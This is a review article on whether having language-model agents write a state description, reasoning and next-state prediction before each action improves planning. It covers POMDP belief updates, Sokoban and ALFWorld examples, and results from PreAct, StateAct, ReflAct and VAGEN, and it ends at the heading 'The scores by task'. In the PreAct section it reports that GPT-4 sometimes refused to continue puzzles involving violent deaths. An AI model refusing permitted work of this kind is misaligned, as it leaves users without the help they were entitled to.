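# Observation, Reasoning and Next-State Prediction Before Each Action in Language-Model Agents: Does the Structure Improve Planning?

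## How a language-model agent acts, and what the format adds

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, the program carries it out in an environment, and the model reads the result and chooses again. The environment may be a web browser, a set of software tools, a robot's surroundings or a simple game. Language models produce text, so the action is also text, such as the name of a move, and the developer decides what else the model writes before it. Some developers ask for only the action, while many let the model reason first in any format. Several research groups now require a fixed sequence at every turn, in which the agent describes the current situation, reasons about it, predicts the situation after its action, and then acts.

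The intuition behind this requirement is that someone who pictures the result of a move before making it should make fewer bad moves. Researchers disagree about whether this holds for language models and about what causes any improvement. It might come from the format itself, from accurate predictions, from what a model learns while training to predict, or from side effects of training that have little to do with prediction.

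### The loop of observation and action

Textbooks on learning agents have described the same loop for decades, according to World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026). The agent acts, its action changes the state of the world, and the agent then receives an observation that informs its next action. The state is the complete situation, including every object and its position, and the observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent.

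In *ALFWorld*, a text environment built by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), an agent might have to find a mug and put it on a desk. It reads a list of the furniture in the room and types commands such as "open drawer 2". The mug's location is part of the state from the start, but the agent learns it only when it opens the right drawer.

Researchers describe the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

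| Symbol | Name | Meaning | In the mug task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_t$ | State | The full situation at turn $t$ | Where every object is, and which drawers are open |
| $o_t$ | Observation | What the environment shows the agent at turn $t$ | The contents of the drawer just opened |
| $a_t$ | Action | What the agent does at turn $t$ | "Open drawer 2" |
| $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ | Transition | The probability of each next state, given the state and action | Drawer 2 is now open and the mug has not moved |
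| $\Omega(o_t \mid s_t)$ | Observation function | The probability of each observation, given the state | An agent at drawer 2 reads about drawer 2 only |
| $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$ | Reward | A number that scores the turn | For instance 1 when the mug reaches the desk, otherwise 0 |
| $h_t$ | History | All observations and actions so far, ending with $o_t$ | Everything the agent has read and typed |
| $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$ | Policy | The probability of each action, given the history and the task $g$ | The language model |

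The aim is to find a policy that maximizes the expected total discounted reward, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a late reward counts than an early one. A language model can serve as the policy without added components, taking the history as a prompt and generating the action as text.

### Acting on a state that is partly hidden

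An agent that cannot see the whole state has to estimate the rest from its history. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the classical method, in which the agent keeps a belief state, a probability for every state the world might be in. Here $b_t(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ at turn $t$. After each action, the agent updates its belief in two steps.

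The prediction step works out where the action should have taken the world, before the agent looks:

$$\bar{b}_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

The update step then corrects this forecast with the new observation, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto \Omega(o_{t+1} \mid s')\, \bar{b}_{t+1}(s')$$

Suppose the mug is in one of three closed drawers, each equally likely. The agent opens drawer 1. Opening a drawer does not move the mug, so each drawer still has probability 1/3 after the prediction step. The agent then sees that drawer 1 is empty. This observation has probability 0 if the mug is in drawer 1 and 1 otherwise, so the update lowers drawer 1's probability to 0 and raises each of the others to 1/2. An agent that keeps no record of these probabilities may well open drawer 1 again.

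Language-model agents do not carry out this arithmetic. Any estimate they make is either implicit in the model's internal computation or written in its text. A written state description is a rough version of the belief, and a written next-state prediction resembles the prediction step. The resemblance is loose because a belief state spreads probability over many possibilities, while a sentence such as "the mug is in drawer 2" states only one. The classical method also uses each prediction to compute the next estimate. In the version of the format used in *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a fresh state description from each new observation and does not adopt its earlier prediction as the estimate.

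### Four test environments

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of small, cheap environments in which researchers can check every state.

- Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid and can never pull them, so some mistakes are permanent.
- FrozenLake is a grid that the player must cross to reach a goal without falling into holes; in its slippery version a move may send the player sideways.
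- ALFWorld offers six types of household task in text, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, and shows the agent only its present location and the effect of its last action.
- ScienceWorld, by Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), has 30 elementary-school science tasks, such as testing whether a fork conducts electricity, spread over ten locations with closed containers that hide their contents.

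In the two grid games, the observation usually contains the whole state, either as an image or as a grid of symbols. A state description then adds no new information, but it may still help, because a model can misread a board it sees in full. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar the symbol grids are to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each step. A Sokoban square can take seven values, so guessing at random among them would give a perplexity of 7, but the model's perplexity was 163.9. Adding the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets in words lowered it. They caution that perplexity here indicates how familiar the text is, not how complex the game is.

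Scores in these environments also depend on set-up details unrelated to prediction. In some ALFWorld tests each prompt lists the actions the environment accepts, and in others the agent has to write a valid command without a list. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, ran the same untrained model both ways. It solved 11.48% of tasks on a single attempt with the list and 0.02% without it.

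### One Sokoban turn, written three ways

The board below comes from an example in *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026). The symbol # marks a wall, an underscore an empty square, P the player, X the box and O the target.

```
######
###P_#
###X_#
###__#
###O_#
######
```

The player stands at row 2, column 4, with rows counted from the top and columns from the left. The box is directly below the player, and the target is two squares below the box. Two moves down solve the puzzle, and in this set-up the agent may give several moves in one answer.

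Three styles of output recur in the research. In action-only output, the agent gives only its action. In free reasoning, it first writes text in any form, as in the widely used ReAct prompting method. The structured format requires a state description, reasoning, a next-state prediction and an action, in that order. Here is how a competent agent might write this turn in each style.

| Part of the output | Structured format | Free reasoning | Action-only output |
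|---|---|---|---|
| State description | The player is at row 2, column 4. The box is at row 3, column 4. The target is at row 5, column 4, and the square between box and target is empty. | No separate part | None |
| Reasoning | The box must move down two squares. The player is already above it, so two moves down will push it there. | The box is under me and the target is further down the same column, so I should push down twice. | None |
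| Next-state prediction | The box will be on the target at row 5, column 4. The player will be just above it, at row 4, column 4. | No separate part | None |
| Action | Down, Down | Down, Down | Down, Down |

The tags now commonly used to separate the parts come from *VAGEN*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025). The tag named "observation" can be confusing because it holds the agent's own description of the current state, not the observation that the environment supplied.

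An agent that reasons freely can still include description or prediction. The example in the table describes the board informally, and another agent might also predict where the box will end up. The structured format requires both at every turn, in fixed positions.

The real agent in *Resolving Action Bottleneck* did worse than the invented one. Reasoning freely, it correctly wrote that the player was next to a box, but then wrote that the target was "directly above the player", where there was only a wall. It answered Right, Up. The move right took the player away from the box, and the move up ran into the wall. The agent used two of its ten moves and received a reward of −0.2 without moving the box.

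The structured format would have required the agent to describe the board, but the description could still have been false. It would also have required a prediction, which the next observation could have contradicted. A benefit is plausible in Sokoban because a bad push may be impossible to undo. Suppose the agent on this board plays Right, Down, Down, Left, Up. The player walks around the box and pushes it up into the corner at row 2, column 4, with walls above it and to its left. No later move can free it. An agent that correctly predicted "the box will be in the top corner" before acting could avoid this push, provided that it took the prediction into account.

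### Why the order of writing matters

A language model generates text from left to right, and everything it has already written becomes part of the input for what comes next. Under action-only output the model samples an action directly from $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$. When it first writes some text $z_t$, the probability of the whole output splits into two factors:

$$\pi(z_t, a_t \mid h_t, g) = \pi(z_t \mid h_t, g)\; \pi(a_t \mid h_t, z_t, g)$$

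In the structured format, $z_t$ consists of the state description, the reasoning and the next-state prediction. Within a single turn, the prediction can influence the action only through the second factor, by shifting the probabilities of the words that name the action. The format does not guarantee such a shift, and the model might choose Down, Down with or without the prediction.

The position of the prediction raises a subtler matter. Zhu points out that the joint probability of an action and the observation that follows it can be factored in two ways:

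$$p(o_{t+1}, a_t \mid h_t, g) = \pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)\, p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, g) = p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, g)\, p(a_t \mid h_t, o_{t+1}, g)$$

On the left-hand route the agent picks an action and then predicts its consequence, while on the right-hand route it predicts the next state and then works out which action leads there. In the structured format, the reasoning has usually named an action before the prediction is written, so the format is closer to the left-hand route even though the prediction comes before the final action. Liu and colleagues make this order explicit by having their agent propose a candidate action, predict the state it would produce, and only then give the action that the environment executes. The prediction tests the candidate, and the agent can still choose a different action. If the reasoning names no action, the prediction is closer to a goal, and the action is a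 guess at how to reach it.

### Three things called a world model

The phrase "world model" goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. World Labs calls it one of the most overloaded terms in AI. Broadly, a world model is anything that predicts how an environment changes after an action. The phrase has three meanings in work on language-model agents.

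One is the text the agent writes, such as "The box will be on the target." This sentence is a small piece of world modelling, and the agent generates it in the same output as the action. Chen and colleagues say that their agent's written predictions are tied to its policy in this way and are not a standalone simulator. The agent predicts the outcome of the move it is likely to make, and may have had little training in predicting the outcomes of other moves.

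The model can also draw on knowledge in its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Internet text describes many events and their consequences, so a model that learns to continue such text may pick up a good deal about what actions do. Zhu cites as evidence research that found representations of the board inside a language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Zhu also warns that a model can produce plausible sequences without having learned accurately what an unfamiliar action would cause.

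The phrase can also mean a separate simulator. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes one built from a language model. It generates the next observation from the history and the agent's current action, and is trained to predict what the environment actually returned. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) studies agents that can call such a simulator as a tool. An agent could in principle use a separate simulator to evaluate several candidate actions before committing to one, whereas the structured format usually produces one prediction per turn.

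A model's knowledge, its written predictions and its actions can be inconsistent with each other. Its weights may encode that a wall stops a box while its written prediction has the box passing through. Or the prediction may be right, but the model may then choose an action that ignores it. Success with an external simulator is therefore weak evidence that written predictions help, and a failure of written predictions does not show that the model lacks the knowledge.

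### How agents train, and how researchers score them

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example text. For an agent, each example pairs a history with the output the agent should give next, and training raises the probability of that output. The model learns to match these outputs whether or not they lead to success.

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks itself, and training makes it more likely to produce the text from well-rewarded attempts. Two common algorithms are proximal policy optimization (PPO), which usually relies on a second network to estimate the expected reward, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with others at the same task. Researchers often combine fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, as Chen and colleagues did, with fine-tuning first.

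A format reward gives the agent credit for producing the required parts of the output, regardless of their content. It can also be a penalty, as in *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which subtracted 0.1 when a response broke the required layout.

An accuracy reward gives the agent credit for state descriptions or predictions that match the environment. It requires access to the true state and a way to compare that state with the agent's text, often a second language model acting as judge. The sentence that placed the Sokoban target above the player would receive the full format reward if it appeared inside the right tags, but it would fail an accuracy check.

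Researchers commonly report results as pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in $k$ attempts. To estimate it they run $n$ attempts at each task, count the $c$ successes, and compute the chance that a random selection of $k$ attempts contains at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If an agent succeeds in one of four attempts at a task, its pass@1 for that task is 1/4 and its pass@2 is 1/2. The reported score is the average over all tasks. Che and colleagues treat pass@1 as a measure of selection, or how reliably a single attempt succeeds, and pass@64 as a measure of coverage, or how many tasks the agent is able to solve. The untrained model that solved 11.48% of ALFWorld tasks at pass@1 reached 56.20% at pass@64. Training can also move the two measures in opposite directions, so anyone claiming that a method "improves planning"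 needs to specify which one improved. Chen and colleagues define pass@1 slightly differently, using the agent's single most probable attempt, whereas Che and colleagues average over sampled attempts.

### The comparison that counts

An experiment can compare the structured format with action-only output or with free reasoning. Better results than action-only output show that writing some reasoning before the action helps, but only better results than free reasoning show that the structure helps.

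Let $A$, $F$ and $S$ stand for the success rates under action-only output, free reasoning and the structured format. The total gain splits neatly:

$$S - A = (F - A) + (S - F)$$

Suppose an agent's success rate were 30% without reasoning, 60% when it reasoned in its own way, and 65% when it used the format. Comparing only the first and last figures would suggest that the format adds 35 points, but the agent could gain 30 of those by reasoning in its own way.

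The difference $S - F$ isolates the effect of the format only if both agents start from the same model and have the same training and number of turns. If only the structured agent receives an accuracy reward, the difference also includes the effect of that extra training signal. The structured format adds both a state description and a prediction, so a gain might come from the description alone. Separating their effects requires further runs that leave out one or the other.

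Free reasoning is also a less stable baseline than it sounds. Wang and colleagues found in *RAGEN* that agents told to reason often went back to choosing actions directly during reinforcement learning when reasoning did not clearly increase their reward. Such an agent is close to an action-only agent. If a structured agent beats it, the gain may come from continuing to reason at all rather than from the structure. A careful experiment therefore also checks what the free-reasoning agent was still writing by the end of training.

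## The case for the format from prompting experiments

The simplest of the four views is that the structure itself improves planning. If so, a developer would only need to ask for it in the prompt, without any training. Prompting experiments suit this question because they test the same model on prompts with and without the structure, so differences in training cannot explain the result.

The best-known prompts each require only part of the structured format. One adds a prediction to free reasoning, and others add a description of the state or a check against the goal. Judging the whole format therefore requires combining results from tests of its parts.

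### From ReAct to PreAct

Most of this work starts from ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. Before ReAct, prompts usually had a model read an observation and respond with an action. ReAct also lets the agent write thoughts, to which the environment returns only "OK". The developer shows the model two solved tasks with thoughts among the actions, and the model follows the same pattern. In ALFWorld, the agent might write that it has found a spray bottle and now needs to take it. It might also split the goal into steps or guess where an object is likely to be. ReAct has no fixed rule about when thoughts occur or what they contain.

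Two years later Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *PreAct*, added a prediction. In their household tasks, a turn goes like this:

1. The agent thinks about its situation and plans ahead.
2. It gives an action.
3. It lists several kinds of feedback the environment might return, with a note on how to handle each.
4. The environment carries out the action and returns the real observation.
5. If the observation fits none of the listed kinds, the agent has to consider why in its next thought and revise its plan.

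The predictions stay in the history, so that by turn $k$ the agent is reading

$$\{o_0, t_1, a_1, p_1, o_1, \dots, t_{k-1}, a_{k-1}, p_{k-1}, o_{k-1}\}$$

where $t$ is a thought, $a$ an action, $p$ a prediction and $o$ an observation. In one household example, an agent was looking for lettuce and had listed "No lettuce in fridge" as a possible result of checking the fridge. When that turned out to be true, it went to look elsewhere. The ReAct agent in the same position began handling other objects in the fridge that had nothing to do with the task.

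PreAct differs from the structured format in two ways. First, the agent writes its prediction after the action, so the prediction can influence only later turns. Second, the agent lists several possible outcomes and a response to each, instead of predicting a single outcome. This list is closer to a belief state, but it mixes prediction with contingency planning, so a gain from PreAct could come from either one.

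### How much PreAct helped

Fu and colleagues compared the two prompts on four kinds of task from AgentBench, a 2023 collection of tests for language-model agents. One kind is household tasks from ALFWorld. In the operating-system tasks, the agent types commands into a Linux terminal, and in the database tasks it writes queries. In the lateral-thinking puzzles, it asks yes-or-no questions to uncover the story behind a strange event. The scores below are percentages of test tasks solved, except for the puzzles, where they measure how much of the story the agent worked out.

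| Task | Test items | GPT-3.5, ReAct | GPT-3.5, PreAct | GPT-4, ReAct | GPT-4, PreAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 50 | 10.0 | 18.0 | 68.0 | 78.0 |
| Operating system | 144 | 16.7 | 20.1 | 37.5 | 43.1 |
| Database | 300 | 39.3 | 45.7 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| Lateral-thinking puzzles | 100 | 11.0 | 14.1 | 29.0 | 24.9 |

PreAct scored higher in six of the eight comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in one, but the individual differences are small. The rise from 68 to 78 on the household tasks is five more tasks out of 50, and the standard error of that difference would be about nine points if the two runs were independent samples. The evidence is firmer on HotpotQA, a set of questions that the agent answers by searching Wikipedia. When the agent chose among several sampled actions at each turn, PreAct scored 70.8 on 1,000 questions and ReAct scored 64.9.

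Fu and colleagues suggest that refusals caused GPT-4's lower score on the puzzles. Many of the stories involve violent deaths, and the model's safety training sometimes led it to refuse to continue. The puzzles are also unusual because neither prompt asked for reasoning, so they come close to testing the effect of adding a prediction to action-only output. One model improved with the prediction and the other got worse.

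In the household comparison, some of the PreAct agent's advantage might come from thinking more often. Fu and colleagues required it to think on every turn, but told the ReAct agent to think "when necessary" and to try to act directly. A follow-up experiment makes this explanation less likely. Fu and colleagues kept the PreAct prompt, so the agent still had to think on every turn, and varied how many past predictions remained in the history.

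| Past predictions kept (GPT-4) | Household | Operating system | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 40.9 | 50 |
| Only the latest | 70 | 42.3 | 51 |
| All | 74 | 43.1 | 51.3 |

When the history held no predictions, the household agent still had to think on every turn but scored 66, slightly below the ReAct agent's 68. More frequent thinking apparently did not help by itself, and the score improved only when the agent could reread its predictions. On the operating-system task, however, the agent still scored 40.9 with its predictions erased, against ReAct's 37.5, so more than half of the gain over ReAct must have come from something else in the prompt. The differences in score are also small enough to be partly noise. The household agent that kept all its predictions scored 74 here and 78 in the main comparison, a gap as large as the supposed effect of keeping one more set of predictions.

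Fu and colleagues think predictions help by making the agent's reasoning more varied and better directed. They compared PreAct's and ReAct's reasoning step by step. On every dataset, PreAct's was more diverse in at least 45% of cases and ReAct's in at most 34%. They also scored the strategic direction of each household attempt from −1 to 3, and GPT-4's average on the test set rose from 1.91 with ReAct to 2.30 with PreAct. Both results fit their explanation, but neither shows that more varied reasoning leads to better actions.

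For GPT-4, PreAct's advantage over ReAct nearly disappeared when the agents also used Reflexion, a method in which an agent that fails a task writes a diagnosis of what went wrong and tries again. With Reflexion, GPT-4 scored 78 under ReAct and 80 under PreAct on the household tasks, and 58.0 and 58.3 on the database tasks. For GPT-4 at least, the prediction seems to have helped largely by giving the model a chance to notice mistakes, which reflection after failure can also do. GPT-3.5 still gained almost ten points from PreAct on the database tasks.

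### Describing the state and checking the goal

Other prompts have the agent describe its current state without predicting the next one. In *StateAct*, Rozanov and Rei (2024) had the agent write the goal, its current state, a thought and an action on every turn. For example, an agent that has to put a clean tomato in the fridge first restates that goal, then records that it is at countertop 2, is holding nothing and has already visited table 1 and countertop 1. After a short thought, it takes the tomato. The list of visited places is the kind of written memory that the agent in the earlier mug example needed to avoid opening the same drawer twice.

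Compared with ReAct, this prompt raised the success rate on ALFWorld from 64% to 77% for GPT-3.5, from 68% to 72% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 73% to 84% for the open model Mixtral-8x22B. GPT-3.5 also took an average of 19.11 steps instead of 31.49. Rozanov and Rei checked the written states against a record of the agent's accepted actions and found them 88% accurate.

The average across five smaller open models rose from 58% to 66%, but Qwen2.5-7B accounts for nearly all of the gain, having gone from 10% to 46%. The other four improved by only 1.5 points on average, and one of them got slightly worse. Qwen2.5-7B may have needed the format just to keep producing sensible commands.

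Rozanov and Rei also tested the parts separately on these five models in ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated online shop), and TextCraft (a text game about crafting items).

| What the agent writes before its action | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51 | 19 | 27 |
| Thought (ReAct) | 58 | 26 | 23 |
| State and thought | 58 | 18 | 34 |
| Goal and thought | 65 | 18 | 30 |
| Goal, state and thought | 66 | 28 | 31 |
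| State only | 51 | 31 | 22 |

In ALFWorld, the goal reminder produced almost all of the gain, and the state description added almost nothing. In TextCraft, the state description helped considerably. In WebShop, adding a state description to a thought lowered the score, although a state description without a thought gave the best result. These results don't clearly show a general benefit from describing the state. The value of each part seems to depend on what information the agent tends to lose track of in a given environment.

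A year later, *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) argued that the state and the goal help most when the agent considers them together. It replaced ReAct's instruction to think and plan with one to "reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal". For example, a ReAct agent might write that it has found a spray bottle and should take it, whereas a ReflAct agent writes that it is at cabinet 2, has found the bottle, and is now closer to placing it on the toilet.

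Kim and colleagues also included an agent that output only actions, so the total gain can be split as described earlier. The table gives success rates on 134 ALFWorld tasks, where $S$ is ReflAct, which has no next-state prediction.

| Model | Action-only, $A$ | ReAct, $F$ | ReflAct, $S$ | $F - A$ | $S - F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 85.1 | 93.3 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 | 53.0 | 66.4 | 9.7 | 13.4 |
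| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7 | 81.3 | 83.6 | 27.6 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 29.1 | 60.5 | 7.5 | 31.4 |

This is some of the best prompting evidence that guiding the content of reasoning can improve on free reasoning. The smallest model again gained the most. GPT-4o gained 8.2 points, which eliminated more than half of its remaining failures. Kim and colleagues also found no task that ReflAct failed and both other agents solved, while ReAct failed some tasks that the action-only agent solved.

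They trace those extra failures to thoughts narrowing the agent's choices. With Llama 3.1 8B, they measured the entropy of the next action, which is high when the model spreads probability over many actions and low when it favours one. The average fell from 1.23 without thoughts to 0.30 with them. When they inserted a false thought into the history, the model shifted towards the wrong action just as readily. If they are right, a thought that starts from the agent's actual situation should be less likely to mislead it.

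However, their results give little support to describing the state alone. Llama 3.1 8B did worse than under ReAct when it described only its state or goal. Describing both and then reasoning about the next action beat ReAct in ALFWorld but not in ScienceWorld or in Jericho, a set of text adventure games. Evidently the agent had to relate the state to the goal, not just describe them.

The ALFWorld comparison is also uneven, because the agent in the ReAct worked example skips the thought on some turns, while the ReflAct example has a reflection before every action. In ScienceWorld, where both examples include text on every turn, GPT-4o's success rate rose only from 55.9% with ReAct to 57.8% with ReflAct. The frequency of this text cannot fully explain ReflAct's advantage, because GPT-4o also improved in Jericho, where the ReAct example includes regular thoughts, though only from four games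 to seven out of 20.

### The objection that agents copy their examples

All these prompts build on ReAct, and a group at Arizona State University has questioned whether ReAct's thoughts do anything useful. In Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, the argument is that success depends mainly on how closely the worked examples resemble the task. The same three researchers extended the experiments a year later. The table shows the ALFWorld success rates from Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*

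| Model | Action-only | ReAct | All thoughts at the start | Placebo thoughts | Examples of a different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 6.6 |

The placebo replaced the thoughts in the examples with a generic line about taking a deep breath and working step by step. Two of the four models did slightly better with this than with real thoughts. Moving all the reasoning to the start of each example helped three of the four. Replacing both examples with ones from a different kind of household task had the largest effect, reducing every model's success rate to below 10% even though the tasks share most of their actions. GPT-3.5-Instruct succeeded in 52% of cases when it had to place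 one object, but in 9% when it had to place two after seeing examples with one.

These results undermine the idea that ReAct teaches a model to plan, but they are weaker evidence that the content of a thought never matters. Claude 3 Opus's score fell from 56.6% to 30% with placebo thoughts, well below its score with no thoughts. Bhambri and colleagues changed the examples only for agents that wrote thoughts, so an action-only agent's score might have dropped sharply too. If so, the problem would lie in learning from examples, not in reasoning before acting.

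The objection does apply to StateAct. Rozanov and Rei reused ReAct's ALFWorld examples, two for each type of task, and added the goal and state lines by hand. The comparison between the two agents is fair because both had closely matching examples, but the advantage may not carry over to tasks without such examples.

Kim and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They cite Verma and colleagues as evidence that ReAct often brings little benefit, but conclude that developers should redesign the thought instead of abandoning it. Their experiments also suggest that newer models depend less on examples that match the task. The only ALFWorld example in their prompts is a simple task of putting one object somewhere, yet GPT-4o with ReAct solved 85.1% of tasks across all six types, including tasks that require heating or cleaning an object or finding two.

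The two groups disagree even about whether free reasoning helps. All four of Kim and colleagues' models did better in ALFWorld with ReAct than with actions alone. In *SkillGen* (2025), adding a thought before each action raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate on ScienceWorld more modestly, from 40.2% to 43.4%. Bhambri and colleagues found the reverse for GPT-4, whose success rate fell from 70% to 26.7%. In their tests, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B solved no ALFWorld tasks under any prompt, though Kim and colleagues got 85.1% and 29.1% from the same models under ReAct. GPT-4o's total failure probably had more to do with how those prompts suited the model than with its ability to plan.

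Such discrepancies are common in this literature. Running ReAct on household tasks with the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, Fu and colleagues reported 10% and Rozanov and Rei reported 64%. They used different prompts and numbers of test tasks. Changing the set-up can thus matter several times more than adding a prediction or a state description. Comparisons within a single experiment remain meaningful, but a gain of five or ten points in one set-up is weak evidence that another would show the same gain.

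### Models that already reason

Newer models have long since replaced the ones in these experiments. Many current models write a chain of reasoning before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for it. An agent told to give only its action may still have reasoned at length beforehand, so it is not an action-only agent in the sense used here. For such models, the format helps only if the required state description and prediction improve on the reasoning the model would have done anyway.

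No published experiment appears to have compared a current reasoning model prompted with and without the full format. The nearest evidence concerns how often an agent should reason. *When Should Agents Think?* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ReAct-style reasoning on every turn with a sparser version, using the small model Qwen3.5-9B without further training. With the sparser version, the model solved 19.85% of ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 18.52% when it reasoned every turn, and 16.4% of WebShop tasks, compared with 15.6%. On a set of difficult search questions, reasoning every turn did better, with 29.25% against 26%. However, the sparser version hardly reduced the amount of reasoning. On ScienceWorld, the average fell only from 2,210 tokens per task to 2,126. A prompt may have limited influence on behavior that training has already established.

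Cheng and colleagues also report scores for much stronger models, including 69.88% on ScienceWorld for GPT-5.5, but they tested these models only with ReAct-style reasoning, so the scores can't be used to compare formats. Developers still put reasoning before actions. *GPTNT* (2026), for example, a benchmark in which agents cooperate in a bomb-defusal game, has a field for thoughts before each action, but the agent may write anything there or leave it empty.

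Stronger models may benefit less from the format. In ALFWorld, StateAct added 36 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 3 for the 14-billion version and 1 for the 32-billion version. The largest already solved 89% of the tasks under ReAct, so it had little room to improve. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* that, among models trained on driving and robotics tasks, written reasoning before the action helped weaker models and could make stronger ones worse. The main counterexample is GPT-4o, which gained from ReflAct but did not reason by default.

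To find out whether the format helps current reasoning models, researchers would have to run one on tasks it often fails, with and without the required observation, reasoning and prediction, and read the reasoning it writes unprompted. If that reasoning already describes the state and anticipates the result of each action, the prompt may only make the agent write the same things twice.

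## The case for the format from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning tests a format more fairly than prompting does, because the agent can practise the format over many attempts and learn to use what it writes. The strongest evidence for the structured format comes from *VAGEN* (Wang et al.), which trained the same small model in five output styles. The structured agent had the best average score, 0.76, compared with 0.67 for free reasoning and 0.28 for action-only output.

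This experiment fills several gaps in the prompting research. It tests the whole format against both baselines, and it tests the state description and the prediction separately. However, about half of the structured agent's lead over free reasoning comes from a single robot task, and some of the lowest scores look more like failed training than poor planning.

### Why an agent that sees images might need the structure

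Wang and colleagues start from the difference between reading about an environment and seeing it. A text environment names the objects near the agent, but an agent given a picture has to work out what it shows, and a camera shows the scene from only one position. A Stanford AI Lab blog post about the project contrasts these partial, noisy views with the "comprehensive and clean" state in text environments. That description is too generous to text environments such as ALFWorld, which hide most of the house, but reading an image certainly adds a source of error.

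From this they conclude that the agent needs two abilities. It has to estimate the current state from what it sees, and it has to anticipate how its action will change that state. In their notation, a hat marks something the agent believes, so the two tasks are

$$P(\hat{s}_t \mid o_t) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\hat{s}_{t+1} \mid o_t, \hat{s}_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

where $\hat{s}_t$ is the agent's estimate of the state and $\hat{a}_t$ is the action it has in mind. Wang and colleagues argue that training should require both at every turn.

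Stanford AI Lab gives two reasons for dividing the agent's output into labelled parts. A training program can find the parts and check them against the true state, and writing them makes the model think more systematically when it chooses an action. Only the second reason supports the view that the structure itself improves planning. The five-way comparison tests that view fairly directly, because none of its agents received a reward for accuracy.

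### Five output styles and a reward for layout

The five styles differ in the text $z_t$ that the agent writes before its action.

| Style | Name in *VAGEN* | What the agent writes before the action | $z_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-only output | NoThink | Nothing | $\varnothing$ |
| Free reasoning | FreeThink | Any text, as long as there is some | Not empty |
| State description only | StateEstimation | State description, then reasoning | $\hat{s}_t, \hat{a}_t$ |
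| Prediction only | TransitionModeling | Reasoning, then next-state prediction | $\hat{a}_t, \hat{s}_{t+1}$ |
| Structured format | WorldModeling | State description, reasoning, next-state prediction | $\hat{s}_t, \hat{a}_t, \hat{s}_{t+1}$ |

The two middle styles still include reasoning, so each amounts to free reasoning with one required part added.

The prompt specifies the layout, and the agent receives a format reward of 0.5 for each turn that follows it. Completing the task adds 10, and each step without completion subtracts 0.1. In Sokoban an agent has at most three turns, so it can earn at most 1.5 for layout, far less than the 10 for solving the puzzle.

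In some tasks, the prompts for free reasoning and for the structured format are very similar. The navigation prompts include a worked example in which a robot looks for a garbage can. In the free-reasoning version, the robot describes where the can is, notes that a counter blocks the direct path, and decides to go left. The structured version divides almost exactly the same sentences between a description and a reasoning part, and adds a short prediction such as "I will be closer to the garbage". The free-reasoning agent is a strong baseline because its prompt also includes an example of describing the scene. Any advantage of the structured agent has to come from the labels, the short prediction, or the requirement to write a description and a prediction every time.

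### The model and the five tasks

All five agents started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters that takes images and text as input and generates text. Wang and colleagues trained it with PPO, using the same settings for every style.

- In Sokoban, the agent sees a picture of a six-by-six board with one box. It has three turns of up to three moves, and every puzzle needs at least five moves.
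- In FrozenLake, it crosses a four-by-four grid with the same limits on turns and moves. The ice is not slippery in this version, although the prompt still warns that it is.
- In navigation, it moves through a simulated home, seeing only what is in front of it, and has to get close to an object. The instruction may describe the object indirectly, as in a request for something luminous to read by at night.
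- In robot manipulation, it controls a simulated arm with commands to pick, place and push at given coordinates. The prompt lists the objects' coordinates without saying which object is which, so the agent has to match them to the picture.
- In image reconstruction, it writes drawing code (SVG) that should reproduce a picture, and has two turns to do so.

The first four scores are success rates, and the last is the average of two measures of similarity between the drawing and the original.

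The argument about partial views applies better to navigation than to the two grid games, because in navigation the target may be behind the agent or blocked from view.

### The scores by task

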